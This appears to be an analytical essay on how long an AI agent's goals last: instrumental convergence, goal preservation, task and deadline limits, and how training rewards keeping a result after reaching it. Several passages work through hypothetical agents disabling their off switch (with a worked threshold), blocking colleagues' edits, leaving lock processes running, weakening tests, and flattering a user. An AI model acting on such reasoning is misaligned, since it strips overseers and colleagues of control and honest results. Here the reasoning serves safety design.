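Instrumental concern can also last a long time. If the agent wants the program to work well for its users for years, and every update has to pass the tests first, the agent has a reason to keep the tests passing for years.

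The same reasoning applies to the agent's own survival. Suppose the agent is the only one that will ever guard or repair the tests. Being switched off would then reduce the value it achieves by about 83 if it counts every step, but by nothing if it needed the tests to pass only once and knows that they have. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is the much broader claim that some things, including survival, resources and keeping one's goals unchanged, would help with such a wide range of final goals that a broad range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

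Gallow tests this claim by asking which action an agent is likely to choose when its desires are unknown. He calls the agent Sia, for "superintelligent agent", and describes her desires with a function that gives each possible world a number, which he treats as random. He assumes that no world is more likely than another to suit her, that she is as likely to rate a world a given distance above the average as the same distance below it, and that her rating of one world gives no information about her rating of another.

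When Sia has two actions to choose from, she is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more, if the ratings follow a bell curve and the description of each world includes what she chose to do, she is more likely to choose an action the less it leaves to chance. An action with many possible outcomes gets the average of their ratings, which tends to be middling, so it is less likely to be the best of three. An action with one certain outcome is more likely to have a very high or very low rating, which makes it more likely to be the best of the three but also more likely to be the worst. The effect is usually modest. In Gallow's illustration, Sia chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

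This favours guarding the tests and deliberately breaking them equally, because both actions make the outcome certain. Gallow measures how little an action leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. Over ten steps, guarding the tests and breaking them both score 1. Leaving them alone, with a 60% chance that they survive, scores about 0.72. If Sia had only these three options, his assumptions would imply a 34.7% chance that she guards the tests, the same chance that she breaks them and a 30.6% chance that she leaves them alone. This is a slight bias towards interfering with the tests, but not towards protecting them over breaking them.

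Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices open later, and another towards preserving one's desires. He finds none towards survival or resources as such, and concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of superintelligence. His method suits an agent we know nothing about. The coding agent has just worked to make its tests pass, which is good evidence that it wanted them to pass. Gallow deliberately sets aside the possibility that training gives an AI a desire to do the task it trained on, so his result has little bearing on an agent that has just succeeded at a known task. The useful question for that agent is still which moments its utility function counts.

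### Whether the agent would keep its goal

An agent that can change its own goals could also stop guarding a result by ceasing to want it, but the standard view is that it won't. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser that considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. The maximiser has to judge the switch by its current goal, and keeping that goal will nearly always lead to more paperclips. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* makes the same argument for any agent that maximises a utility function and is clever enough to foresee that an action would alter that function.

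Sometimes, though, an agent has reason to let its goal change. Häggström thinks that an ultimatum from a more powerful AI could plausibly persuade the maximiser to switch goals. Gallow describes an agent that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button reverses the change. This agent achieves its present goal best by letting that goal change.

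After success, the argument applies only to some utility functions. If the agent that counts every step gave up the goal, it would lose 83 units of utility, because it is the tests' only guard. Keeping the goal therefore helps protect the tests. The agent that needed the tests to pass once, and knows that they did, loses nothing by giving up the goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the standard view. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis concerns means-rationality, because it should apply to agents with any ends. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't amount to failing to take a required means to any goal the agent has. Suppose the coding agent wants the tests to pass at step ten, gives up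 this goal at step three, and does nothing when a colleague breaks them at step six. The agent never fails at a goal it still has, because none of its goals has failed at step three, and by step ten, when the tests are failing, it no longer has the goal that they pass.

The natural reply is that the mistake happens at step three. The agent still has the goal when it decides to drop it, and it can foresee that nobody else will look after the tests. Keeping the goal is a means to what the agent wants at that moment, and the agent fails to take it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive its later self of something it needs to reach its goal. But they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself, because the failure can then occur only after the agent no longer has the goal.

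Critics answer that the irrationality lies in the choice rather than in the later failure. Someone who wants to open a safe tomorrow and throws away the only key today is irrational today, even if she has lost interest in the safe by the morning. This reply seems decisive for an agent that maximises expected utility. At step three, seven steps remain, and dropping the goal lowers the chance of passing tests at step ten from 1 to 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. The agent scores both options with the utility function it has at step three, so dropping the goal scores about 0.30 lower and the agent keeps it.

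The result would be different if the agent scored each future moment by whatever utility function it will have at that moment. But such an agent would have a reason to adopt a trivially easy goal, such as that the test files exist, and then do nothing. Southan and colleagues don't rely on such an agent. They claim only that giving up a goal breaks no rule of means-rationality, not that the agent gains by it. The remaining disagreement is about what it is to have a goal. The critics think an agent never fully had a goal if it is indifferent to whether the goal will be met after it drops it.

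The timing argument is stronger for goals that resemble intentions. The meeting assistant from agent programming drops its goal when the condition its programmer wrote for dropping it comes true, and this isn't irrational. If an AI has goals of this kind, rationality alone may not make it keep them. But an agent that can rationally drop a goal won't necessarily do so. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes achieving it more likely, which is enough reason to expect many agents to keep their goals while the outcome is still at risk.

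## Limiting a goal by its task or by a date

A designer can't rely on an agent that tends to keep its goals to drop one that has no stated end, so the goal itself has to specify when it ends. There are two obvious ways to do this. A *task-scope bound* ends the goal when a defined piece of work is complete, while a *time-based expiry* ends it at a set time, whether or not the work is complete.

### What counts as a task

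Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, asks how to build a very capable AI that someone could safely tell to paint every car on Earth pink. The hard part is getting it to *just* paint the cars. It might also paint anything that could conceivably be a car, or use tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted.

Yudkowsky calls a goal a *task* if an agent can satisfy it as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" isn't a task, because more effort always means more paperclips, anywhere and at any time. "Fill this cauldron by one o'clock" concerns a single cauldron, has a deadline and gives no reward for extra water, but it still isn't a task for a broom that maximises expected utility. The broom is never certain that the cauldron is full,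 so it always expects some benefit from adding another bucket. Whether a goal is a task therefore depends on how the agent chooses plans as well as on the goal's wording.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to let the broom accept any plan with at least a 95% probability of getting the cauldron at least 90% full. This makes the broom a *satisficer*, which doesn't look for a better plan once it has one that meets its threshold. The 95% threshold allows the broom to stop. The 90% tolerance on the water level wouldn't by itself stop a maximiser, which might never be certain that the level had reached 90%.

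Suppose the coding agent needs 95% confidence that its tests have passed, and one clean run gives it 97%. A second run would raise that to 98.5%. A maximiser prefers the second run unless the effort outweighs the gain. For the satisficer, stopping now already meets the threshold, so its rule gives it no reason to look for a better plan.

The rule permits stopping but doesn't require it. Flooding the whole workshop also fills the cauldron with more than 95% probability, and building a second broom that maximises might too. Yudkowsky points out that a satisficer has no limit on how much optimising it will approve of, so it may approve of rewriting itself as a maximiser. Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* raises the same worry. It is an early entry in *Mild Optimization*, an online index of writing on the problem.

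A designer can add a rule for choosing among the acceptable plans, but the obvious rules have problems. An agent that always picks the acceptable plan with the least effort might put great ingenuity into saving the last bit of effort, perhaps by getting something else to do the work. Yudkowsky similarly objects that an agent that minimises its side effects might freeze everything within reach so that nothing changes. The quantilizer, proposed in 2015, draws a plan at random from the best few per cent of some range of ordinary plans. If extreme plans are rare in that range, the agent will seldom pick one.

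Satisficing also reduces checking much more than it reduces guarding. The agent from the previous section wants its tests to be passing in ten hours' time, and each hour it leaves them unguarded carries a 5% chance of a break. If it needs a 0.95 chance of success, it can leave them unguarded for only one of the ten hours. If it needs 0.90, it can leave them for two. So a satisficer guards a little less than a maximiser, but it still guards, because its goal concerns a later moment.

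### Four limits on one goal

Suppose a developer instructs the coding agent on Monday morning. In one version of the instruction, the agent is done when the test suite passes once. In the others, it has to get the tests passing and keep them passing until Friday at 17:00, until the release ships, or indefinitely. The table shows what each version gives the agent reason to do, assuming it maximises expected utility and effort counts slightly against a plan.

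| Limit | Work finishes early | Result breaks afterwards | Work unfinished at the limit | Agent doubts its evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite passes once | Stop | Nothing | Can't arise: the goal lasts until the tests pass, even if they never can | Rerun the tests; the clock is irrelevant |
| Friday at 17:00 | Guard until Friday | Repair before the deadline, ignore after it | Stop with tests failing | Rerun the tests until Friday; perhaps continue past 17:00 in case the clock is fast |
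| Release ships | Guard until the release | Repair before the release, ignore after it | Stop if the company ships anyway; continue if it cancels | Rerun the tests; check whether the release really shipped |
| None | Guard indefinitely | Repair whenever it happens | Can't arise | Keep rerunning the tests; the clock is irrelevant |

Working faster ends a goal sooner if the goal stops at the first success, but it leaves the agent more time to guard the result if the goal runs until a fixed date. If the tests pass at noon on Monday and the goal runs until 5 p.m. on Friday, colleagues' edits are a threat to the agent's goal for another 101 hours.

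If the tests can't pass, perhaps because one of them needs a service that the company has closed down, a date is the better limit. An agent told to work until Friday stops then and returns a failing suite, while an agent that is done only when the suite passes has no point at which to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents repair tasks that were deliberately made impossible to finish without outside help. About a third of the runs continued until they reached their step limit, and a completion test alone would never have ended those runs.

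The release is a looser limit than the date because nobody knows when it will come and the agent may be able to affect its timing. If the agent's utility is 1 when the tests are passing at the moment of release, every hour of waiting adds a risk that they will stop passing, so the agent gains by getting the company to ship early. If its utility grows with every hour of passing tests before the release, it gains from a delay. The agent can't change when Friday at 17:00 comes. Tampering with its own clock wouldn't help if its goal refers to the real time, because a false clock would only lead it to act at the wrong hour.

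The agent might still doubt the clock. Suppose it shows 17:00 on Friday and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that it is an hour fast. Guarding for another hour then adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 to the chance of success, which even a slight preference for saving effort outweighs. This doubt also shrinks while the agent does nothing, because once the clock shows 18:00, the deadline has passed even if the clock was an hour fast. Waiting does not reduce doubt about whether the tests passed on Monday.

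### The errand for milk

Some argue that a goal with a limited scale, such as filling one cauldron or making a million paperclips, also needs a time limit, or the agent will keep checking its success forever. In Gallow's example, the goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. "As soon as possible" gives the agent a reason to deliver the milk quickly, but no reason to stop checking afterward that the carton isn't empty.

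Now suppose the AI has to deliver the milk within ten minutes. After the deadline, it has no reason to check whether the milk came, because it can no longer fix a failure. Without a deadline, an AI that finds an hour later that it went to the wrong door can still deliver another quart, and late milk is better than none. Whether the milk came by minute ten is equally settled in both cases, so that can't be why the deadline ends the checking.

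How much this matters depends on how quickly a late delivery loses value. Suppose the value of the milk starts at 1 and halves every hour, and the AI is 99.9% sure that it made the delivery. Checking after an hour, and replacing the milk if necessary, is worth at most 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. After a day, a delivery is worth about 0.00000006, and a check is worth at most a thousandth of that. An AI that gives no weight to effort would still check. Any other AI would stop checking at some point, probably on the first day. So the argument is right that a small job can go on for ever, but a penalty on effort or a threshold of confidence can end it, just as a date can.

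### What a deadline leaves open

A deadline does not limit effort before it. A maximiser with ten minutes to deliver milk might send orders to every shop in town and clear the road of other traffic, as long as each measure slightly raised the chance of the milk arriving.

How much harm an agent can do before its deadline depends on the agent and the job. Suppose a coding agent has ten hours of useful work before its deadline and thinks its colleagues may switch it off at the start. Disabling the switch would take two hours, leaving eight for the work. If it leaves the switch alone, it gets 10 × (1 − *q*) hours of work done on average, where *q* is the probability that its colleagues use the switch. Disabling the switch is therefore worthwhile to the agent if *q* is above 20%. If the deadline were two hours away, disabling the switch would never be worthwhile, because no time would remain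 for the work. Short deadlines are safer for this reason, though less so for an agent that can disable a switch in a minute.

A deadline also allows the agent to guard the state until the deadline passes. As in the previous section, it may lead the agent to do most of this guarding in the last few hours, when its colleagues are probably also rushing to finish their changes.

A process the agent started can keep running after its goal expires. Suppose that on Wednesday the agent starts a process that reverses any edit that makes a test fail. At 17:01 on Friday the agent no longer cares about the tests, so it has no motive to switch the process off. The following week its colleagues still can't make such edits to their own files, although the agent's goal never required this. Yudkowsky's requirements for painting the cars include an abort button that also stops any machines the AI has built,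 since switching off the AI alone would leave them running.

An agent with no interest in what happens after Friday may also accept later harm in exchange for a small benefit before then. For example, it could give an outsider permanent access to the company's systems in return for help with the tests on Thursday.

A developer can write the date into the goal, so that nothing after Friday counts, or leave the goal as it is and have a timer stop the program. The timer is worse if the agent cares about what happens after Friday, because it gives the agent a new reason to lock the files. The agent that values every hour of passing tests can guard them itself while it expects to keep running. In its last hour before the timer, it can protect them only by locking the files permanently. On the earlier figures, that lock is worth about 83 to the agent, against a one-time penalty of 5. The same lock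 is worth 0.05 to an agent whose goal ends an hour from now.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains rules against both problems. A model working on its own must have an agreed scope that includes a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model must stop acting until someone confirms a new scope. Its sub-agents must keep to the same scope and obey requests to stop. A separate rule, which limits the model to goals that follow from its instructions, would rule out caring about the tests after Friday. The rule on sub-agents wouldn't cover a file lock, but OpenAI also wants models to favour measures that are easy to reverse.

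Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on Yudkowsky's list that he would prefer to reduce nearly all of these problems to learning. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid them. This could cover the forgotten process too, but only if the people judging the plan check what will still be running after it ends.

### What a completion test has to get right

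Limiting a goal to its task removes the reason for most of this guarding, because the goal still counts as achieved if the state is later undone. But the limit depends on a test of whether the task is complete. An agent that passes the test too soon abandons unfinished work, and one that never passes it never stops.

An agent's own tests are weaker evidence of success than they seem. Yang, Xue and colleagues (*Done, But Still Working*, 2026) studied about 6,000 runs in which eight openly available models tried to repair real software faults. They scored the code at intermediate stages with tests hidden from the agents. In about 30% of the runs where an agent's own test passed, the hidden tests failed. A pass is nearly conclusive if the task is only to make the visible tests pass, but it justifies only something like 70% confidence that the fault is repaired. That is well short of Yudkowsky's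 95%, so a satisficer whose task is to repair the fault would be right to carry on.

Carrying on often achieves little, however. One model that Yang and colleagues studied ran 18 more commands after its first pass, and in one of its two setups, at least 80% of those runs ended with the model submitting the code it already had. They also tried a rule that stops a run once the same code has passed twice. On 386 new runs, this saved 23% of the cost and reduced the share of repaired faults by one percentage point, although their statistical test couldn't rule out a loss of more than two points. A second pass on unchanged code adds little evidence about that code, and may be useful mainly as a sign that the agent has finished making changes.

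Further work can also undo a correct result. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) found that in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct repair, the agent later broke it and submitted the broken version. Stopping at the first correct repair would have prevented this, but the agents had no access to the tests used to identify it.

Designers also have to decide who applies the completion test. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys 17 software frameworks for running agents. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's, a run normally ends when the model replies without calling a tool, whether or not the work is complete. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which the agent submits a certificate of completion and a fixed program checks it against a trusted description of the task and an unalterable record of evidence. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.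 This makes unfinished work less likely to pass as complete, but if the task is impossible, the agent has to continue after every check.

The wording of the condition matters too. For Claude Code's goal command, Anthropic advises users to state how the agent should prove success and what it must not change, such as any other test file. Without such a constraint, the agent could complete the task by weakening the tests. A similar shortcut is harder to prevent when the goal is the laptop buyer's satisfaction. If the assistant is done once she says she is satisfied, it can finish sooner by flattering her choice, and no hidden check would reveal the flattery.

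### Combining the limits

A goal limited by both its task and a date ends at success or on the date, whichever comes first, so it ends even if the task is impossible. "Make the tests pass once, and stop by Friday at 17:00 in any case" ends on Monday if the tests pass that day, and on Friday if they never pass. "Keep the tests passing until Friday at 17:00" has the same date, but if the tests pass on Monday, the agent has to keep them passing for four more days. A developer who writes "until" but means "by" therefore sets a different goal from the one they intended.

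Anthropic suggests the first kind of combination for Claude Code, with a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" added to the condition. Claude Code also ends a goal if the checking model judges it impossible. But if the user resumes an unfinished session, Claude Code resets its turn count and timer, so a limit that runs from the start of the work may be less firm than a calendar date. Claude Code also postpones the completion check while the agent still has a command running in the background. If the agent left a process running to guard the tests, that process would therefore help keep the goal open, at least until a periodic check-in led the agent to stop it.

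Different failures call for different limits:

- *Guarding after success.* A task-scope bound removes the reason for it. A date only shortens it.
- *Endless checking.* This needs a threshold of confidence, a price on effort, or a date after which a repair no longer counts.
- *An impossible task.* A date or a cap on turns will end it. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* classes such caps as a "backstop, not evidence of task completion", so somebody still has to look at the result.
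- *Too much effort before the limit.* A budget and a list of permitted tools address this directly.
- *Protection that outlasts the job.* The protection needs its own expiry, such as a lock that lapses on Friday, or its removal has to be part of the task.

In an example from OpenAI, an assistant about to book a business trip to London first proposes a list of reservations, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline for making them. The list limits the task, and the budget limits spending, which a deadline alone would not do.

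### When the user wants the result to last

All these limits have a drawback for a user who wants a result maintained after it is first achieved. An assistant that is done once a meeting is in everyone's calendar won't notice if a participant later drops out. The natural end for such work is often an event, such as the meeting itself or a project's acceptance of a code change that an agent has been watching. But the event may never happen. Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* describes recurring tasks that expire after seven days, so an agent watching a change that nobody accepts will stop even if its user has forgotten the task. A user who still wants the change watched has to ask again.

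Another option is to keep the lasting part outside the agent's goal. Anthropic describes routines that run on a schedule until someone turns them off, while each task within them ends when its own goal is met. For the coding agent, this could mean a fresh run every hour that repairs any broken tests and then ends. If the tests have a 5% chance of breaking each hour and repairs are quick, a break lasts half an hour on average, and the tests are failing about 2.5% of the time. But the agent has no reason to block a colleague's edit during any run, because a test that breaks after the run ends doesn't count against that run's goal.

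Limiting an agent's goal to a single run works well for tests, but not for things that nobody can repair. An agent that runs every hour can't restore a file whose only copy has been deleted. Keeping the file safe requires an agent that looks ahead, so the designer has to give it a maintenance goal and accept that it will have reasons to guard the file. The designer can still restrict how it does so, for instance by letting it make copies and warn people but not lock them out, and can set a date when the goal expires unless someone renews it.

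## What training rewards after the state is reached

A designer who writes an agent's goal by hand can specify when the goal ends, but developers don't write most of a language model's goals. In reinforcement learning, they have the model attempt tasks, score the results, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model learns from this the goal of making tests pass, nobody has specified when that goal ends. When it ends depends partly on the scores and partly on how the model generalises to situations that never affected them.

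### Why a learned goal might have no end

Carlsmith argues that goals don't come with time limits by default, partly because trainers would have to do extra work to make a model indifferent to everything after a certain moment, and they may not know how. In the example of the maths problem, the model gets five minutes. "Solve the problem I've been given" is a natural goal for it to learn, since pursuing it earns high scores, and that goal has no five-minute limit. Carlsmith compares a model that still cares at minute six with people who give less weight to the future only because they can't predict or affect it.

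The example concerns a goal that the model has failed to reach. A solved maths problem stays solved, so a model that solves it has nothing left to protect, but tests that pass now can fail later. For a coding agent, having no time limit could mean that it never gives up trying to get the tests to pass, or that it never stops trying to keep them passing. Carlsmith's argument supports the first possibility more directly. A model could learn the goal as "the tests pass at some point" as easily as "the tests pass from now on".

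A model may also keep track of simulated steps, words or clicks rather than the calendar time an episode covers. Carlsmith imagines an assistant that learns to finish each job within 100 clicks and keystrokes, because that is its limit in training. That limit doesn't restrict how many days the job takes, since the user might take a week to reply. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a within-episode goal has to be limited to some amount of calendar time.

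Some goals, such as Carlsmith's example of giving an honest answer, don't need a time limit to end, even if the model has no concept of an episode. A coding agent could have such a goal for its report of the test results, but a world-state goal like "the tests pass" can't end that way.

Carlsmith also gives reasons to expect the opposite. By definition, what happens after the episode never affects how training adjusts the model, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about it. And if the model gives up reward during the episode for the sake of something later, training makes that behaviour less likely. For example, the maths model might calculate that the problem is more likely to be solved eventually if it spends its five minutes writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it within the next century, but training would penalise it for writing the letter.

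If trainers suspect that a model wants gold coins over all time, not only during the episode, they can offer it more coins later in exchange for some of its coins now, and train it not to accept. Even without such offers, Carlsmith expects a model with beyond-episode goals to waste some effort on consequences that don't affect its score. How much this lowers the score depends on what the trainers measure and when they measure it.

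### What the score can distinguish

Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the coding agent gets its tests passing at step 4. As before, unguarded tests have a 5% chance of breaking at each later step, and they stay broken unless the agent repairs them. Assume for now that guarding and repairing carry no penalty.

An agent could stop at step 4, guard the tests until step 20, or leave its colleagues alone and repair any break by the next step. The trainers could end the episode as soon as the tests pass, grade the tests once at step 20, or give a point for every step from 4 to 20 when the tests pass.

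With one grade at step 20, the tests have to survive 16 steps. If the agent has stopped, its average score is 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44. With a point per step, there are 17 points available, and an agent that has stopped gets on average

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁶ = (1 − 0.95¹⁷) / 0.05 ≈ 11.6.

| Scoring | Reach and stop | Reach and repair | Reach and guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
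| One grade at step 20 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 1 |
| A point for each passing step | 11.6 | 16.2 | 17 |

If the episode ends at success, all three agents get the same score because they have no chance to behave differently, so training can't favour one over another. A late grade strongly favours keeping the tests passing, or at least having them pass at the last step, which is all that "settled" requires on a finite record. An agent that ignored every break until step 19 and then repaired the tests would score as well as one that repaired each break promptly. Awarding points at every step would penalise that delay.

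Neither kind of later scoring strongly favours one way of keeping the tests passing. Guarding beats repairing by 0.05 on a single grade, so the two get different results in about one episode in twenty. That difference is small compared with the ordinary variation between episodes, but it favours guarding, which gets in colleagues' way. Trainers who prefer repairs could easily reverse it by penalising each blocked edit.

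Suppose two agents both guard the tests until step 20, but one would stop at step 21 and the other would continue for years. Both score 1 on a late grade and 17 on repeated grades, so neither method distinguishes them. Trainers could wait until step 200 to grade, which would show which agent was still guarding the tests then, but not whether it would continue at step 201.

### When guarding has a cost

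Suppose each step of guarding deducts *c* from the score. If the episode ends at success, the agent never guards, so the trainers never deduct *c*. Ending the episode therefore leaves what the agent would have done next unchanged, rather than teaching it to stop.

Trainers who want to teach stopping have to let the episode continue after the tests pass. They could run it to step 20 and give one point if the tests passed at any time. An agent that stops would score 1, and an agent that guards would score 1 − 16*c*. Ending the episode when the tests pass also rewards reaching the state once, but it doesn't penalise guarding.

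If the only grade comes at step 20, guarding throughout beats doing nothing when *c* is below 0.56 / 16 = 0.035. When *c* is somewhat higher, the agent does best by guarding only near the end, like the earlier agent whose goal was set for step ten.

With a point per step, the pattern reverses. Early guarding is worth more because passing tests have more steps left in which to earn points. If *c* is 0.2, the best plan is to guard for 12 steps and stop for the last four, which scores about 14.1. An agent that guards until step 20, because it wants the tests to pass afterwards too, scores 13.8. Training does work against its lasting concern, as Carlsmith expects, but the penalty is only about 2% of the score, and there is none if guarding loses no points. Carlsmith accepts that training has some slack, so a goal can survive despite scoring below the best.

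### Simulated robots that reach a target and leave it

*A tale of two goals* (2025) notes that reaching a goal may or may not end the episode, depending on the task. A pole-balancing agent, for example, has to keep the pole upright until time runs out. *AnyBody* (2025), a set of tests for robot arms, uses both designs. When the arm has to reach a point, the episode has a fixed length, so that the arm learns to stay there rather than just pass through. When it has to push an object over a line, the episode ends as soon as the object crosses.

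In *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues compared simulated robots trained to hit a target as soon as possible with robots trained to stay on it for a set number of consecutive steps. They measured how often a robot reached the target at all and how many of an episode's 1,000 steps it spent there.

A humanoid trained only to hit the target reached it in every test when its network was large enough. But it lunged at full speed and fell over on arrival, so it spent almost no time there. When the objective required 32 consecutive steps on the target, the humanoid slowed down as it approached, kept its balance, and spent nearly 600 steps there. The behaviour extended well past the rewarded period, presumably because a humanoid that can balance for 32 steps has learned most of what it needs to balance for 300.

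A four-legged "ant" that had also learned only to hit the target behaved differently. It overshot, but then turned round and came back, and it spent more than 800 of the 1,000 steps at the target. Its objective did not reward staying, but a robot that has learned to head for a target from wherever it is will also head back whenever it leaves, unless something signals that the task is over. An observer would find this hard to distinguish from a goal of maintaining the state by restoring it whenever it is lost.

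The ant could walk back, but the humanoid couldn't recover from its fall. A robot arm that had learned only to get a cube to a target hit it too hard, so the cube overshot and spent almost no time there. An agent that has learned only to reach a state can therefore seem to have learned to maintain it if the state is easy to restore. The difference becomes obvious only when the state is hard to restore.

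An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target. Some agents had episodes of 1,000 steps and earned a point for every step on the target, with or without a further reward for getting closer. Others lost a point for every step until the arm reached the target, which ended the episode. In later tests of 5,000 steps, the agents whose training episodes had ended on reaching the target got there two to three times faster and stayed there longer.

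This seems to contradict the sums above, since the agents that held the state best had never received any reward for holding it. The definition of success probably explains this. The episode ended only when the arm reached the target at almost zero speed, and the other agents struggled to slow down that much. Vasan and colleagues had in effect made stability part of the target state, since an arm that has nearly stopped tends to stay where it is. A coding equivalent would be a task that counts as complete only when the tests pass and an automatic check protects them.

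Ending an episode at success can also give an agent a reason to avoid success. *SCoCaT* (2026), a paper on training agents to dock a spacecraft, proves that an agent does best never to dock if hovering near the dock keeps earning reward, while docking ends the episode and earns nothing more. Vasan and colleagues' agents had the opposite incentive, because they lost a point for every step before success. Whether termination makes an agent stall or hurry therefore depends on whether it was gaining or losing reward beforehand.

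### Language-model agents on long tasks

The usual method for training coding agents is closest to giving one grade at step 20. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a process in which the agent attempts a task, a test suite checks the final result, and training adjusts the model accordingly. One incorrect change after hours of good work can reduce the reward to zero, so the agent has a strong incentive not to undo what it has already achieved.

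If only the agent can change the files, the 5% chance of a break falls to zero, and an agent that stops at step 4 scores as well as one that guards. Only the agent's own later work can break the tests. Training in such a sandbox teaches the agent to be careful with its results and perhaps to recheck them, which is a narrower lesson than guarding. The agent has no colleagues to block, so training neither rewards nor penalises blocking them.

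*Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tests earlier results during tasks with many stages, such as turning six months of messy retail records into a clean database. After every turn, a program grades the whole workspace from 0 to 1. Each stage gets no more credit than the lowest-scoring stage it depends on, so damaging an early result can also remove the credit for everything built on it.

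This looks like a reward for every step, but it isn't. The agent gets the *change* in the grade, so it gains when it completes a stage and loses the same amount if it later destroys that work. If Φₜ is the grade after turn *t*, and the grade starts at zero, the changes add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_(T−1)) = Φ_T.

The intermediate grades all cancel in the total. Suppose a stage is complete at turn 4, broken at turn 9 and repaired at turn 12. The agent gets +1, −1 and +1, which adds up to the same total as if the stage had never broken. Hu and colleagues multiply this total by 0.25 and add 1 if the agent submits a workspace that passes a strict final check. The repeated tests make it easier to identify which action helped or hurt, but an agent can't earn more by holding a result for longer.

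Hu and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent with the grade itself after every turn. Runs became longer, and more of them ran out of available text before submitting anything. Training credited each action only with the grade that immediately followed it, so the agent wasn't learning to plan for a long series of rewards. But every additional turn in a nearly finished workspace earned a high grade, and submitting ended these rewards. The effect on performance was small. With five attempts at each of 18 test tasks, the model trained this way solved one task, and the model trained on changes in the grade solved two.

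A reward can also encourage stopping. In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to control a simulated robot arm by writing code. The model gets a reward of 1 if the scene ends in the right state and it has declared that it is finished, but only 0.25 if the scene is right and it never declares this. Declaring success when the scene is wrong brings a penalty of 0.3. The model also gets small penalties for anything it does after solving the scene, even just looking. If it continues for 15 requests with every goal met, the trainers end the episode and give it the 0.25.

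These rules reward checking before the declaration but not guarding the result after success. Suppose the model is 90% sure it has put a bowl in the right place. A check that would reveal a mistake in time to fix it could change a score of −0.3 into 1, so it raises the expected score by up to 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13. But if the bowl is already in place, each further check slightly lowers the score.

Training on these rewards made the model less likely to stop too soon. False declarations of success fell from 7.1% to 2.1% of 240 test episodes, and the average number of requests fell from 39 to 33. But the training didn't make the model better at declaring success once it had succeeded. Going by Fan and colleagues' percentages, the model failed to do so in 8 of the 133 scenes it solved before this training and in 15 of the 177 it solved afterwards. On a larger test with changed layouts and instructions,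 the figures were 17 of 357 and 42 of 471. The penalty for false declarations may have made the model hesitant, or the model may have solved some of the harder scenes just as its budget ran out.

Models also learn when to stop from examples, without any reward. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained a model to imitate recordings of a stronger one, and varied how much of each recording it learned from. The model tended to give up too early when trained on short extracts. When trained on the longest, it recovered from more errors but also tended to continue when it should have stopped. In one task, writing a program to collect data from a web page, it often produced a working program, then noticed a minor formatting problem and broke the program while fixing it.

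The model with the longest extracts solved this task in five of eight attempts, while one with extracts half as long solved it in all eight. Eight attempts are few, and some other tasks showed the opposite pattern. Still, the model broke the working program because it had learned a general tendency to keep going, not because it was guarding the program. That tendency helped when the result was wrong and did damage when it was already right.

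### What carries over after the last step

An agent can only learn to stop guarding at step 20 if it can tell when step 20 is. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which was rewarded for moving forward in episodes of fixed length. When the hopper's inputs included the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and the fall that followed didn't affect its score.

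Pardo and colleagues also trained a version that treated the time limit as an interruption. When time ran out, the training method added an estimate of the reward the hopper would have earned by continuing from its last position. It based the estimate on experience of similar positions with time left. After training in episodes of only 200 steps, this hopper could keep hopping for at least a million steps.

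The hopper never received reward from step 201 or later, so by Carlsmith's definition its behaviour extends far beyond the episode. It probably responds only to its current position, without tracking time, so a good hop at step 199 is also a good hop at step 200,000. Its continued hopping therefore doesn't show that it cares about the distant future. The experiment shows that trainers influence what happens after the cut-off even though they never observe it, because they choose whether the training method counts later reward as zero or estimates it.

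Rewards based on forecasts may become common as tasks get longer. *KLong* (2026) trains agents on tasks that can take more than 12 hours. It treats these as too long for reinforcement learning on the whole task, so it starts with shorter time limits and extends them in stages. Carlsmith points out that trainers who want a model to maximise a company's profit over a year can't wait a year for each result. They can instead reward actions that seem likely to bring long-term profit. If the model learns to care about the profit, and not just about impressing its trainers, they will have deliberately given it a goal that extends beyond the episode.

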